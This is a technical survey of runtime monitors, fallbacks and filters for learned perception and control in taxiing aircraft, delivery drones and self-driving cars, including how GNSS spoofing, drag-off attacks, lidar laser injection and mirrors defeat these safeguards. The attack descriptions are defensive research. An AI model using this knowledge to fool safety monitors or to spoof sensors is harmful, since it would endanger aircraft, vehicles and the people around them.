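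The morning image with the painted strip shows why the third kind is necessary. It was a clear picture of a runway in good light, conditions any designer would permit, and a check for unfamiliar images might well accept it. The monitor that Gupta and colleagues built uses only the image, like the second kind, but its labels come from the failures of one network and one steering rule, so it doesn't fit neatly into the scheme.

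### How a detection score works

Dario and colleagues use a simple out-of-distribution monitor that reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. To set the accepted range for each number, the designers collect its values from all the training images, fit a smooth curve to them and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a new image if any of its four numbers falls outside the accepted range.

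Suppose the designers set each range to exclude the lowest 1% and highest 1% of training values, and the four numbers vary independently. An image like those in training then passes all four checks with probability 0.98⁴, so the monitor rejects about 8% of ordinary images. Excluding only 0.1% at each end reduces this to 0.8%, but the wider ranges also let through more of the dim or hazy images on which the network fails. The training images contain few or no such cases, so the designers cannot use them to calculate how many the monitor will miss.

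### The 2026 landing experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that draws a box around the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an answer as correct only if the network drew a single box that closely matched the true one.

The operational monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with a fixed approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor used the four image properties. The third monitor recorded the ranges of the network's values just before its final output for correct detections in training. It rejected any detection whose values fell outside those ranges. The percentages below are of all test images.

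| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since together they reject about half of the wrong answers. However, the three monitors also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would remove wrong answers amounting to about 8% of all images, close to the 9.7% in the table. Among the images that pass all three monitors, the network is still wrong on 18%, compared with 20% without any monitor. The out-of-model-scope monitor alone achieves almost the same improvement while rejecting only a fifth as many correct answers.

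This comparison is slightly unfair because the operational monitor is meant to enforce the approach path, not to predict errors. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 19% of the images, far more than the 8% calculated above for familiar images. This suggests that 22 runways are too few to represent the other 79.

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers damaged the test images in five ways at three levels of severity, which gave 15 settings. The operational monitor took no part because the damage did not change the aircraft's recorded position. At medium severity, the results were as follows, again as shares of all images:

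| Damage | Network wrong | Wrong answers rejected, out-of-distribution | Wrong answers rejected, out-of-model-scope | Correct answers rejected, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 45.1% | 44.6% | 12.8% | 53.7% |
| Out of focus | 42.1% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 57.9% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 5.7% | 58.7% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |
| Random noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 3.7% | 40.0% |

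The out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost every image with noise or defocus, which is why it seems excellent on them. It did this even with the mildest noise, when the network was still right on 68% of the images. Rejecting so many images can be acceptable if such image damage is rare and the aircraft has another way to land.

The result for frosted-glass blur is more worrying. The monitor rejected 19% of these images, about the same share as for undamaged images, although the network's error rate had nearly doubled. Presumably this blur left the four image properties largely within their normal ranges. The out-of-model-scope monitor did not make up for this, and under the heaviest noise, where the network was wrong on 82% of the images, it caught 5%. It relies on the internal values of a network that the damage has already disturbed.

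Dario and colleagues consider the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, and better ones exist, so the exact percentages matter less than where each kind does well or falls short.

### A fallback that stays within reach

An alarm helps only if the controller can still take a safe action. Gupta and colleagues had their aircraft slow down by 0.01 m/s for every image that the monitor flagged. At 25 images a second, an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s needs 20 seconds and 50 m to stop if every image is flagged. The share of starting states from which the aircraft left the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, so most of the unsafe starting states remained unsafe.

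*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller designed to avoid situations it can't recover from. It builds on model predictive control, a method that plans ahead. The *fallback-safe* version makes two plans at every step. One uses the camera to pursue the task. The other is an emergency plan that relies only on sensors the researchers assume will keep working, such as those that measure the aircraft's speed.

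The emergency plan must end in a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the system can stay safe indefinitely without the camera. For a taxiing aircraft, these are the states where it is stopped on the runway. The plan must also work for every true position and heading within a chosen error limit of the current estimate, here 1.3 m and 7°.

Both plans must begin with the same action, so the rest of the emergency plan is still valid after that action. If the next image triggers the alarm, the controller carries out the rest of the emergency plan, which it made before that image arrived, and doesn't need the bad estimate.

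Suppose a runway's edge is 6 m from the centreline, and the network estimates that the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline and pointing 2° outwards. Within the network's error limits, the aircraft could be 4.3 m from the centreline and pointing 9° outwards. If it needs 15 m to brake in a straight line, it could drift another 2.3 m sideways and cross the edge. The controller must therefore avoid this state. If the aircraft slows down by about a quarter beforehand, its braking distance drops to 8 m and it stops at most 5.6 m from the centreline. This safety margin makes taxiing slower even when the camera works.

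Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road and land if its vision failed. With their method, the drone slowed down near the road and crossed only once it had a plan for reaching the other side without the camera. With a simpler controller that looked for an emergency plan only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. Stopping is not always the right fallback. In another simulation, the drone's vision failed while it was landing, and the safe action was to climb away.

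### Setting the alarm from recorded failures

For the taxiing tests, Sinha and colleagues trained their own network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. They simulated other times of day, rain and snow. In a demonstration with the ordinary controller, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

Their monitor used an *autoencoder*, a model that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it too had trained only on images from clear mornings, it rebuilt unfamiliar images badly, and the difference between the original and rebuilt images was the detection score. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded 100 runs in which the simulator supplied the true position. In each run where the network's error exceeded the limit, they noted the score when it first did so.

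Suppose that 49 of the recorded runs contain such a fault, and the designers set the alarm just above the fourth-lowest of the 49 scores. If the next fault comes from the same mix of conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 possible places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest four, and so fails to trigger the alarm, is 4 in 50, or 8%. The general guarantee is slightly weaker. For a chosen tolerance δ and n recorded faults,

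P(no alarm by the time of the fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1)

which gives 10% here. This technique, *conformal prediction*, requires no assumption about how the network or the autoencoder works. A poor score makes the monitor raise more false alarms but does not break the guarantee. It is the reverse of a threshold set on ordinary images, which fixes the false alarms and leaves the misses open. The drawback is that designers have to collect failures first, and a guarantee of 5% needs at least 20 of them.

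In 900 test runs, the share of missed faults stayed below the guaranteed limit at every setting. The false alarm rate was close to zero for limits as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left the runway.

These are good results, but the test weather came from the same mix as the calibration weather. If real conditions differ from that mix, the formula gains an extra term for the difference, which nobody can measure in advance. A monitor calibrated on rain and snow therefore offers no firm guarantee in dust. The method also assumes that the speed reading is always correct, but an attacker or a fault could corrupt it. It has no procedure for resuming normal taxiing after a false alarm.

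### Repairing the image instead

Engineers can also try to clean up the image so that the system can continue its task, which a fallback would abandon for safety. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed a repair network between the camera and the controller. It selects one of several specialised sub-networks for each image. In simulation, it also blanks out everything except the robot and the objects the robot needs.

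They tested the repair on eight simulated control tasks with seven kinds of damage, including rain, haze, motion blur and low light. The kind of damage changed every five steps on average. The damage reduced the controller's average score from 769 to 562, and the repair raised it to 730. The repair recovered 93% of the lost score in one task and 10% in another.

The team also used a real robot arm that put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster, with 20 attempts per condition:

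| Condition | Cube, no repair | Cube, repaired | Cup, no repair | Cup, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

Repairing both camera images took only 1.3 milliseconds, about 1% of the time the controller needed to choose its actions. But the repair network had trained on artificial versions of the same kinds of damage. With six kinds it had not trained on, scores in simulation averaged 70% to 97% of the score with clean images. The robot's controller also worked well with rain, haze and compression without any repair, and the team chose blur and low light for the full trials because those disrupted it most.

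Fang and colleagues tested robots, not aircraft, and their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the taxiing simulations. The two methods also address different problems. Repair can restore details that blur or noise has weakened, but it can't recover a car or a centreline that left no trace in the image, and anything it adds there comes from its training data. Repair wouldn't have helped with the painted strip either, because that image was sharp and the error came from the network. Blanking out everything except the centreline might have helped, since it would do automatically what the manual patch did.

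When repair fails, the controller receives no warning. In the trials with blur and dim light, the repaired arm failed in 12 of 80 attempts, and an aircraft would need a fallback for such failures. A monitor that checks only the repaired image could accept a bad repair because the image looks clean, so the check for unfamiliar inputs should come before the repair step. The aircraft could then continue through mild blur and brake when the original image is too different from anything the repair network has handled.

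## False satellite positions and learned drone separation

Some of the safeguards in the taxiing and landing experiments rely on other sensors, such as satellite positioning. Those sensors can also give wrong readings, often because of deliberate interference. A transmitter on the ground can make a satellite receiver lose its position or calculate a false one. Airliners encounter such interference every day, but they have pilots and other means of navigation. Small delivery drones have fewer backups, and researchers have simulated what happens when a learned controller has to keep drones apart using wrong positions.

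### How a receiver calculates its position

A *global navigation satellite system* (GNSS), such as the American GPS or the European Galileo, is a group of satellites that broadcast precisely timed radio signals. Each signal carries the satellite's position and the time of sending. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is inexact, which adds the same error to every distance:

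ρ_i = |x − x_i| + c · b

Here ρ_i is the measured distance to satellite i, x and x_i are the positions of the receiver and the satellite, c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. One microsecond of clock error adds about 300 m to the measured distance. The receiver must solve for b and its three position coordinates, so it needs at least four satellites.

*Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise. It takes little power because the signals travel about 20,000 km and are very weak on arrival. *Spoofing* replaces the signals with imitations. If the imitation of one satellite's signal arrives 0.2 microseconds late, the measured distance to that satellite grows by 60 m. A spoofer can make the receiver calculate almost any position by choosing a suitable delay for each satellite.

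*Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*, a European Space Agency report on an annual test of such attacks, explains that jamming makes the blue dot on a phone's map disappear, while spoofing puts it in the wrong place. In the terms used earlier, jamming causes a dropout and spoofing causes a forged reading.

A receiver with five or more satellites in view can check whether all the distances fit one position. This exposes a single bad signal but not a spoofer who imitates every satellite, because the false distances can all fit the same false position.

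Cryptography can let a receiver reject signals that lack a valid signature. In September 2026, according to ESA, receivers at the Norwegian test calculated a position from Galileo's new encrypted signals for the first time, using five satellites during a two-hour trial. A receiver that rejects forged signals still has no position if the real ones are too weak to pick up, but a missing position is easier to recognise than a false one.

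### Interference with airliners

EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains why spoofing is a greater risk than jamming. Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving satellite signals, but spoofing can take longer to notice, and no cockpit alert distinguishes the two. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, adds that current aircraft and ground systems do not detect spoofing automatically.

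CANSO cites a count by the pilots' network OPSGROUP, in which jamming and spoofing incidents worldwide rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day that August. Flight recordings show a slower rise. The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, gives 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures include spoofing only when the receiver also loses its signal, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

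On its web page of affected airspace, EASA (2026) listed 49 flight regions for the 30 days to 25 November 2026 and marked ten of them for spoofing. EASA identifies likely jamming from the accuracy rating that aircraft broadcast with their positions. For spoofing, it looks for pairs of positions that would require a physically impossible speed. Like any rate check, this misses slow drift. A false position that drifts at 5 m/s changes an airliner's apparent speed only from, say, 250 to 255 m/s, but after an hour it is 18 km off.

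False satellite positions have already changed how crews fly. CANSO describes an aircraft that was about to land in clear weather in April 2024 when its ground-proximity warning sounded at 1,800 feet. The crew broke off the landing. The published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000 feet, but they climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, and no other aircraft happened to be above them.

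The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a warning about terrain that isn't there. EASA reports several cases in which crews climbed in response to such warnings. It also notes that terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings, so a crew climbing because of a false terrain warning may get a late warning about another aircraft, or none. IATA also lists the opposite error, in which the system gives no warning when the aircraft is near terrain. CANSO fears that pilots who have had many false warnings will ignore a true one.

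A single false signal can disturb several systems at once, which makes it a common-cause failure. The aircraft gets both its time and its position from the satellite signal. If its clock is wrong, ground computers may cut off text messages between the crew and air traffic control. The aircraft also broadcasts its false position to others. According to CANSO, spoofing can affect some inertial navigation systems too, because they track movement with motion sensors but use satellite positions for correction. EASA therefore advises airlines to make sure that backups for broken equipment don't rely on GNSS. Some effects outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found many cases in which a receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover.

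Pilots and conventional avionics fly these aircraft, so the incidents show what can reach a learned controller's input but not how a trained network would respond. They also show how much the outcome depends on other sources of position. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reported that suspected jamming disrupted GPS on around fifty aircraft for about twenty minutes on 9 November 2026. Seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam reported problems, and all landed safely using other systems.

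EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) followed a letter in which 13 EU states called for immediate action. When EASA (2026) presented the plan in March, it said that aircraft can operate safely without GNSS, though with less resilience. The plan relies on better monitoring and procedures in the near term, with avionics that resist interference to follow only in the longer term.

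### A learned policy that keeps drones apart

Small drones have fewer alternatives to GPS. In the planned traffic systems, each drone works out its position from GPS and broadcasts it to nearby drones, and there may be no radar to check these broadcasts. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system) points out that every entry in a drone's observation can then be wrong at once, because its own position and its neighbours' positions all come from GPS. Even without an attack, signals that bounce off tall buildings take longer to arrive, which causes position errors of 10 to 60 m.

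In July 2026 Zongo and Wei, who also co-wrote that paper, published *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, a study of how to handle such errors once a policy is in use. They simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode, cruising at 20 m/s on routes roughly 10 km long that cross and merge. The drones must stay at least 100 m apart. They call any closer approach a near mid-air collision, but the term used here is *separation loss*, because two drones 95 m apart are in no immediate danger of touching.

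Every drone runs its own copy of the same policy. Once a second, the policy slows the drone by 2.57 m/s, holds its speed or speeds it up by 2.57 m/s. It can't make the drone turn or climb. The network learned this policy through reinforcement learning with accurate positions. In the group's earlier paper, the score falls slightly as soon as a neighbour comes within 500 m and falls sharply within 100 m, so a policy scores better if it acts early.

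### Which true positions fit a reading

Zongo and Wei model a degraded reading as a mixture of the true state s and a false state ξ:

o = (1 − R) · s + R · ξ, with |ξ − s| ≤ κ in every component

R is 0 for a perfect signal and approaches 1 for a completely false one. The limit κ is 60 m for each position coordinate and 2 m/s for speed. The simulated attacker chooses ξ to hide danger by making neighbours appear farther away and making converging neighbours seem to be moving apart.

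Subtracting s from both sides gives o − s = R · (ξ − s), so the reading is never more than Rκ from the truth. A controller that has only the reading can turn this around. The true state must be somewhere in the set

U(o, R) = { s : |s − o| ≤ Rκ in every component }

A drone has no information about how bad its signal is, so the designer assumes an upper limit, R_max. With R_max = 0.7, each position coordinate may be wrong by up to 0.7 · 60 = 42 m, so the drone could be anywhere in a square with sides of 84 m centred on its reported position.

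The *worst-case state* is the most dangerous state in this set. For two drones, it puts each one 42 m closer to the other than reported, so their separation is up to 84 m less than reported. The method also adjusts each speed by up to 1.4 m/s so that the drones converge faster.

Suppose one drone follows another along a straight route. The readings give a gap of 234 m, with the rear drone at 18.6 m/s and the front one at 16.4 m/s. At those speeds, the gap would take about a minute to shrink to 100 m. In the worst-case state, the gap is 150 m, the rear drone flies at 20 m/s and the front one at 15 m/s, so the gap would shrink to 100 m in ten seconds.

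The 84 m correction applies separately in the east–west and north–south directions. If the drones are 200 m apart in each, the correction reduces the distance between them from 283 m to 164 m.

The published formula doesn't always give the worst case. It moves both drones by the full 42 m even when they are less than 84 m apart along an axis, which can move them past each other. For example, if two drones are 200 m apart east–west and 10 m apart north–south, the formula turns the 10 m into 74 m on the opposite side and gives a distance of 138 m. The smallest distance consistent with the readings is 116 m.

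### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* is a formula h(s) for the safety margin. It is positive when the system is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Zongo and Wei use

h(s) = (|r|² − 100²) + α · (r · v)

where r is the position of one drone relative to another, v is their relative velocity and α is a weight in seconds. The first part is positive when the drones are more than 100 m apart. The second is negative when they are converging, so two drones on a collision course have a smaller margin than two that are flying apart at the same distance.

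The controller may take an action only if the margin doesn't shrink too fast:

h(s_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(s_k)

With the study's value of γ = 0.2, the margin may lose at most a fifth of its value in each one-second step, so a margin that starts positive stays positive. The system remains safe indefinitely if the controller can satisfy this rule at every step and the model of the drones' motion is correct.

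In the worst-case state from the example, with α = 5 s, the margin is 150² − 100² − 5 · 150 · 5 = 8,750, so the next margin must be at least 7,000.

| Action of the rear drone | Margin one second later | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | about 4,900 | no |
| Hold speed | 7,400 | yes |
| Slow down | about 10,000 | yes |

### Overriding the action or correcting the observation

Zongo and Wei built two defences on the same worst-case estimate. Neither requires retraining the policy.

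*Action filtering* gives the policy the original reading and then tests the policy's chosen action against the barrier rule in the worst-case state. If the action fails, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes. The shield for delayed glucose readings similarly had to allow for every state the system might be in.

*Observation filtering* replaces the policy's reading with the worst-case state and carries out whatever the policy chooses. In the example, the network receives a gap of 150 m closing at 5 m/s, and the designers rely on it having learned to slow down in such situations.

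The team tested 21 levels of degradation from R = 0 to R = 1, with 100 episodes for each setting. Action filtering did not measurably change the number of separation losses at any assumed R_max. With R_max at 0.7 or less, the filter seldom changed an action. With R_max at 1.0 and good signals, it changed nearly every action without improving the results.

Observation filtering with R_max = 0.7 reduced the mean rate of separation losses from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode. The study lists the rates at six of the levels:

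| Degradation R | Losses per episode, no filter | Losses per episode, corrected observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The average closest distance between drones also rose, from 250 m to 375 m. At R = 1, the correction still prevented most of the losses, even though the true error could reach 60 m, more than the 42 m assumed in the filter.

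In the first row, where signals were perfect, the correction raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.08 because the drones reacted to dangers that weren't there. That is eight losses instead of two in 100 episodes, and chance could explain part of such a small difference. But the filter also made results worse on good signals when R_max was 1.0, so the effect is probably real.

This drawback matters because the filter can't measure R and therefore corrects every reading. If the figures are right, the filter adds 0.06 losses to an average episode with good signals and prevents about 0.22 in one with degraded signals. Leaving it on all the time would reduce total losses only if more than about a fifth of episodes had degraded signals. An operator could switch it on only when a monitor detects interference, but then it would not protect against spoofing that the monitor misses.

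The choice of R_max involves the same trade-off. With R_max at 0.1, the filter allowed for errors of only 6 m per coordinate, and losses stayed high once R reached 0.25. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. They did not measure how much deliveries are delayed when drones slow down more often.

### Why correcting the observation worked better

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the time horizon of each method. The barrier rule uses the distance and closing speed of drones over the next second. The policy learned from whole encounters, in which a small change of speed now can avoid a conflict much later. An override interrupts the policy's speed adjustments, whereas a corrected observation lets the policy begin them earlier.

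The barrier rule works well with two drones on one route. In the example, it lets the rear drone hold its speed for another two seconds and then makes it slow down, with 40 m to spare even in the worst case. But if a third drone is close behind, slowing down increases the distance to the drone in front while reducing the distance to the one behind, and the best choice may depend on what all three do over the next half minute.

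The effect of varying the weight α is consistent with this explanation. Action filtering did worse as α increased from 1 s, and at 20 s it led to more separation losses than using no filter, because the rule reacted to converging drones that the policy would have handled safely. Observation filtering gave similar results at all four values of α. Action filtering's sensitivity to α also weakens the case against it, since a better-designed barrier might narrow the gap with observation filtering. Zongo and Wei note that other researchers have had good results by training the barrier and the policy together. Their own barrier was hand-designed, added after training and limited to three coarse actions.

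They conclude that the advantage should extend to any controller that has learned to behave safely in training. That goes beyond the evidence, which comes from one policy, one barrier formula and one kind of traffic.

Action filtering has the advantage that an engineer can prove properties of the barrier rule without understanding the network, which may matter to a regulator. Observation filtering has no standalone guarantee, because nothing blocks the action if the policy responds badly to a corrected observation. Corrected observations might also be unlike anything in the training data, although Zongo and Wei saw no sign that this caused problems.

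However, the proof depends on its assumptions. Separation losses still occurred even though the action filter almost always found an action that satisfied its rule, probably because the filter's prediction changes only the speed of the drone it controls. In the simulation, neighbouring drones also adjust their speeds every second.

Both filters rely on the heading, which the drones get from a compass and motion sensors. Zongo and Wei warn that an attacker who could falsify the heading could defeat the correction by making a head-on approach look like a crossing. Both filters also depend on an assumed error limit of 60 m, which comes from measured errors among buildings. Real spoofing can move a position much farther. At the Norwegian test, phones on land showed positions out at sea. A correction of 42 m does not protect against a false position several kilometres away, though a check for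 impossible jumps might catch it.

The correction can also be needlessly cautious, because it assumes that two drones' position errors point in opposite directions. Two drones close together may receive nearly the same false signals. If both positions shift 42 m to the east, the calculated distance between them is still correct.

All these results come from simulation. The study compared the two filters with each other and with an unprotected policy, but did not test other methods, such as the reachability analysis used for the taxiing aircraft.

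### Training the policy with false positions

The group's earlier paper took a different approach and trained the policy on readings that are false with probability R. To choose a false reading, the simulated attacker uses the *critic*, a second network that estimates the future score V from a traffic state S:

Ξ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

The gradient ∇V measures how the estimate V changes with a small increase in each number in S. The attacker shifts every number by its full limit in the direction that lowers V. If V rises by 0.01 for each metre that a neighbour is farther east, the attacker moves the neighbour's reading the full 60 m west, which lowers V by about 0.6. This method needs only one gradient calculation instead of a slow search for the worst reading, but the result is exact only if V is linear over the whole range of possible errors.

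The researchers first train a policy and a critic on accurate positions and freeze both. They then train a new policy against the attacker, with two extra penalties. One penalises the policy for choosing differently on true and false readings of the same situation, and the other for departing from the frozen policy when readings are accurate. With the first penalty alone, the drones had many separation losses even when every reading was accurate. A policy can avoid that penalty by ignoring its input, which may be why the second is also needed.

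The paper also proves a limit on how much of the expected score false readings can cost:

expected loss ≤ γR / (1 − γ) · Q_max · √(2B)

In this formula, γ is the weight given to future scores (0.99 here), Q_max is the largest possible absolute score, and B measures how much the policy's choices differ between true and false readings. The loss grows at most in proportion to R, but the limit can be very loose. With R = 0.35 and B = 0.01, it is 4.9 times Q_max, although two scores can never differ by more than twice Q_max. The limit also applies only to the average score and does not limit the number of separation losses.

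In simulation, the ordinary policy kept separation losses near zero up to R ≈ 0.25, and the specially trained one did so up to R ≈ 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 losses per episode and the specially trained one about 5. The two did equally well with accurate readings, so this defence, unlike observation filtering, did not visibly worsen normal performance. The paper compared it only with the ordinary policy, so simpler training with random errors might have worked as well.

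These numbers can't be compared directly with those for the filters, because R means something different in each study. At R = 0.35, about a third of the readings in the training study are wrong by the full 60 m per coordinate and the rest are accurate, whereas every reading in the filter study can be wrong, but by no more than 21 m. The attacks also differ. The filter study's attacker hides danger, while the training study's attacker looks for the reading that the critic rates worst, which usually means making the traffic look more dangerous than it is.

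Zongo and Wei expect the two defences to complement each other, because training improves the response to danger and the corrected observation makes danger harder to hide. They have not yet tested the combination.

Slow spoofing would challenge both the training method and the observation filter. In a *drag-off* attack, the spoofer matches the real signals, takes over the receiver and then gradually moves the calculated position away from the true one. The training study decided independently at each step whether to falsify the reading, so accurate readings kept arriving between false ones, and it expects a smaller benefit against persistent attacks. The observation filter can handle a persistent error, but only up to its assumed limit. A position error that grows by 1 m/s reaches 42 m after 42 seconds, but changes the apparent speed of a drone cruising at 20 m/s by only 5%. To notice the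 drift, the drone needs a position from a source that the spoofer doesn't control, such as a camera that tracks the ground.

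## Forged laser and camera signals against self-driving cars

A camera that tracks the ground could expose a false satellite position, but attackers can falsify camera input too. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues describe how light projected onto the ground can make a drone drift by giving its downward-facing camera false features to follow. The cameras and laser-based lidar sensors on self-driving cars have the same weakness. Researchers have tested these attacks in the laboratory and on a car travelling at 60 km/h, but seldom on a system that combines several kinds of sensor.

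### How false light becomes a false object

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared light and measures the time Δt until each one returns. The light travels out and back, so the distance is

d = c · Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, so the surface is 30 m away. If it returned 10 nanoseconds earlier, the surface would appear 1.5 m closer. The sensor repeats this in many directions several times a second. The results form a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional set of dots in which a neural network looks for cars, people and other objects.

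The travel time doesn't show which path the light took or where it came from. False light from an empty direction adds a point where there is nothing, and enough such points can look like a car. False light brighter than a real echo can overwrite it, making the object appear to move or vanish.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) showed that a mirror can create a false surface in a lidar's data or hide a real obstacle, using only the lidar's own light. If a pulse hits a mirror 5 m away and then a wall 4 m from the mirror, it returns by the same route, and the lidar records a surface 9 m straight ahead, 4 m behind the mirror. If the mirror reflects the pulse onto bare ground instead, the lidar records bare ground and misses an obstacle behind the mirror.

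A camera records only brightness and colour, so software has to infer what an object is and how far away it is. A forged image therefore needs no precise timing. Strong light can wash out part of the picture, a projection can add a shape, and a printed pattern can make a network misread a sign or miss a vehicle. Sound can blur the picture by disturbing the motion sensors that stabilise it. However, a printed pattern can't adjust as the camera's view of it changes with distance, angle and light. Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks difficult but possible when both the car and the object are moving.

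### One phantom car, from the sensor to the brakes

Zhang and colleagues mapped each attack's path from the sensor to the car's movement. In their main example, a laser creates a phantom car ahead of a self-driving one. At every stage, the error takes a new form and can be stopped.

| Stage | What the error has become | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | a cluster of false points | too few points, or too narrow a spread |
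| Detection | an object labelled "car" | a detector that rejects sparse clusters |
| Fusion | an object in the combined list | a camera or radar that detects nothing there |
| Tracking | an object with a path | gaps between successful frames |
| Prediction | a forecast that the object will get in the way | rules that skip or smooth the forecast |
| Planning and braking | a hard stop | a phantom too far away to require one |

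Hard braking normally requires an obstacle close ahead, and close phantoms are the hardest to create because closer objects return more echoes. A lidar that sends a pulse every 0.2° horizontally and vertically gets about 90 echoes from the back of a car 50 m away, but about 2,200 from one 10 m away. Zhang and colleagues consider phantoms within 5 m difficult to create against modern sensors. They also point out that a phantom some distance ahead may cause hard braking if it appears to be moving towards the car's path. If it is 3 m to the side of the path and appears to approach it at 2 m/s, the software predicts a conflict in 1.5 seconds.

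The phantom also has to last for several frames, because tracking software corrects brief faults. If an attack succeeds in 90% of frames and each frame is independent, it has a 53% chance of succeeding in six consecutive frames. At a 50% success rate per frame, that chance falls below 2%. But trackers keep following objects through short gaps in detection, so once the tracker has accepted the phantom, the attack no longer has to succeed in every frame.

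An attack that hides a real obstacle also has to be nearly continuous, because trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection. To cause a collision, it must keep the obstacle out of the combined list until the car is too close to stop. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 20 m to stop. A phantom obstacle only makes the car stop unnecessarily, so a crash usually also requires a vehicle behind that fails to stop in time.

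Some errors cause harm only in particular traffic situations. Failing to recognise a stop sign, for example, is dangerous if other traffic is crossing and the car has no map that records the sign.

### Attacks that nobody has tested on a complete system

Zhang and colleagues' main table lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only 4 of them against sensor fusion. Nobody has shown whether data from a second kind of sensor would have overridden the false data in the other 55.

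Many researchers test an attack on a simple chain of a detector, a tracker and a predictor, but real driving software has additional rules. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo also smooths objects' paths and may skip the forecast for an object that is barely moving. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car made a self-driving system brake hard to give way to the car. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would make no forecast for a parked car.

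Testing a single component can also underestimate an attack, because later stages can enlarge a small error. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with three changes to recorded driving data:

- They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history, and the software stopped forecasting its movement.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. A detector that combined camera and lidar then missed a vehicle 10 m ahead.
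- They shifted the self-driving car's own estimated position by less than a metre. The software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

These experiments show what the software does once the error exists. They involved no physical attack or moving car. The maps rest on expert judgement. Fifteen specialists each checked the map of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated it correct or largely correct on every aspect of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the map treated uncertainty.

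### Tests on real vehicles

In 2015 a team demonstrated false lidar returns at a range of one metre. A 2019 paper by Cao and colleagues showed that a detection network could mistake a few well-placed false points for a vehicle, so an attacker would need far fewer points than a realistic car would require. They tested the attack indoors and in a simulation with Apollo. Zhang and colleagues question whether a real laser could reliably reproduce point patterns that researchers optimise on a computer.

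Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented much more demanding tests in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, at a security conference in February 2025. In the earlier physical tests they list, no target moved faster than 5 km/h and no attacker was more than 15 m away. The table compares their results with those from the mirror experiments. Autoware is an open-source driving system.

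| Test | Speed | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues: laser hides an object | 60 km/h | from 110 m to 20 m | at least 96% success |
| Sato and colleagues: the same on a lidar with coded pulses | up to 60 km/h | down to 40 m | 100% success |
| Sato and colleagues: laser hides a mock car, Autoware drives | 5 km/h | up to impact | the vehicle hits the mock car |
| Yahia and colleagues: mirrors create a phantom, Autoware drives | 8 km/h | varies with the mirror's angle | the car stops |
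| Yahia and colleagues: mirror hides a traffic cone | stationary | 4 m | the cone is missing from the software's map |

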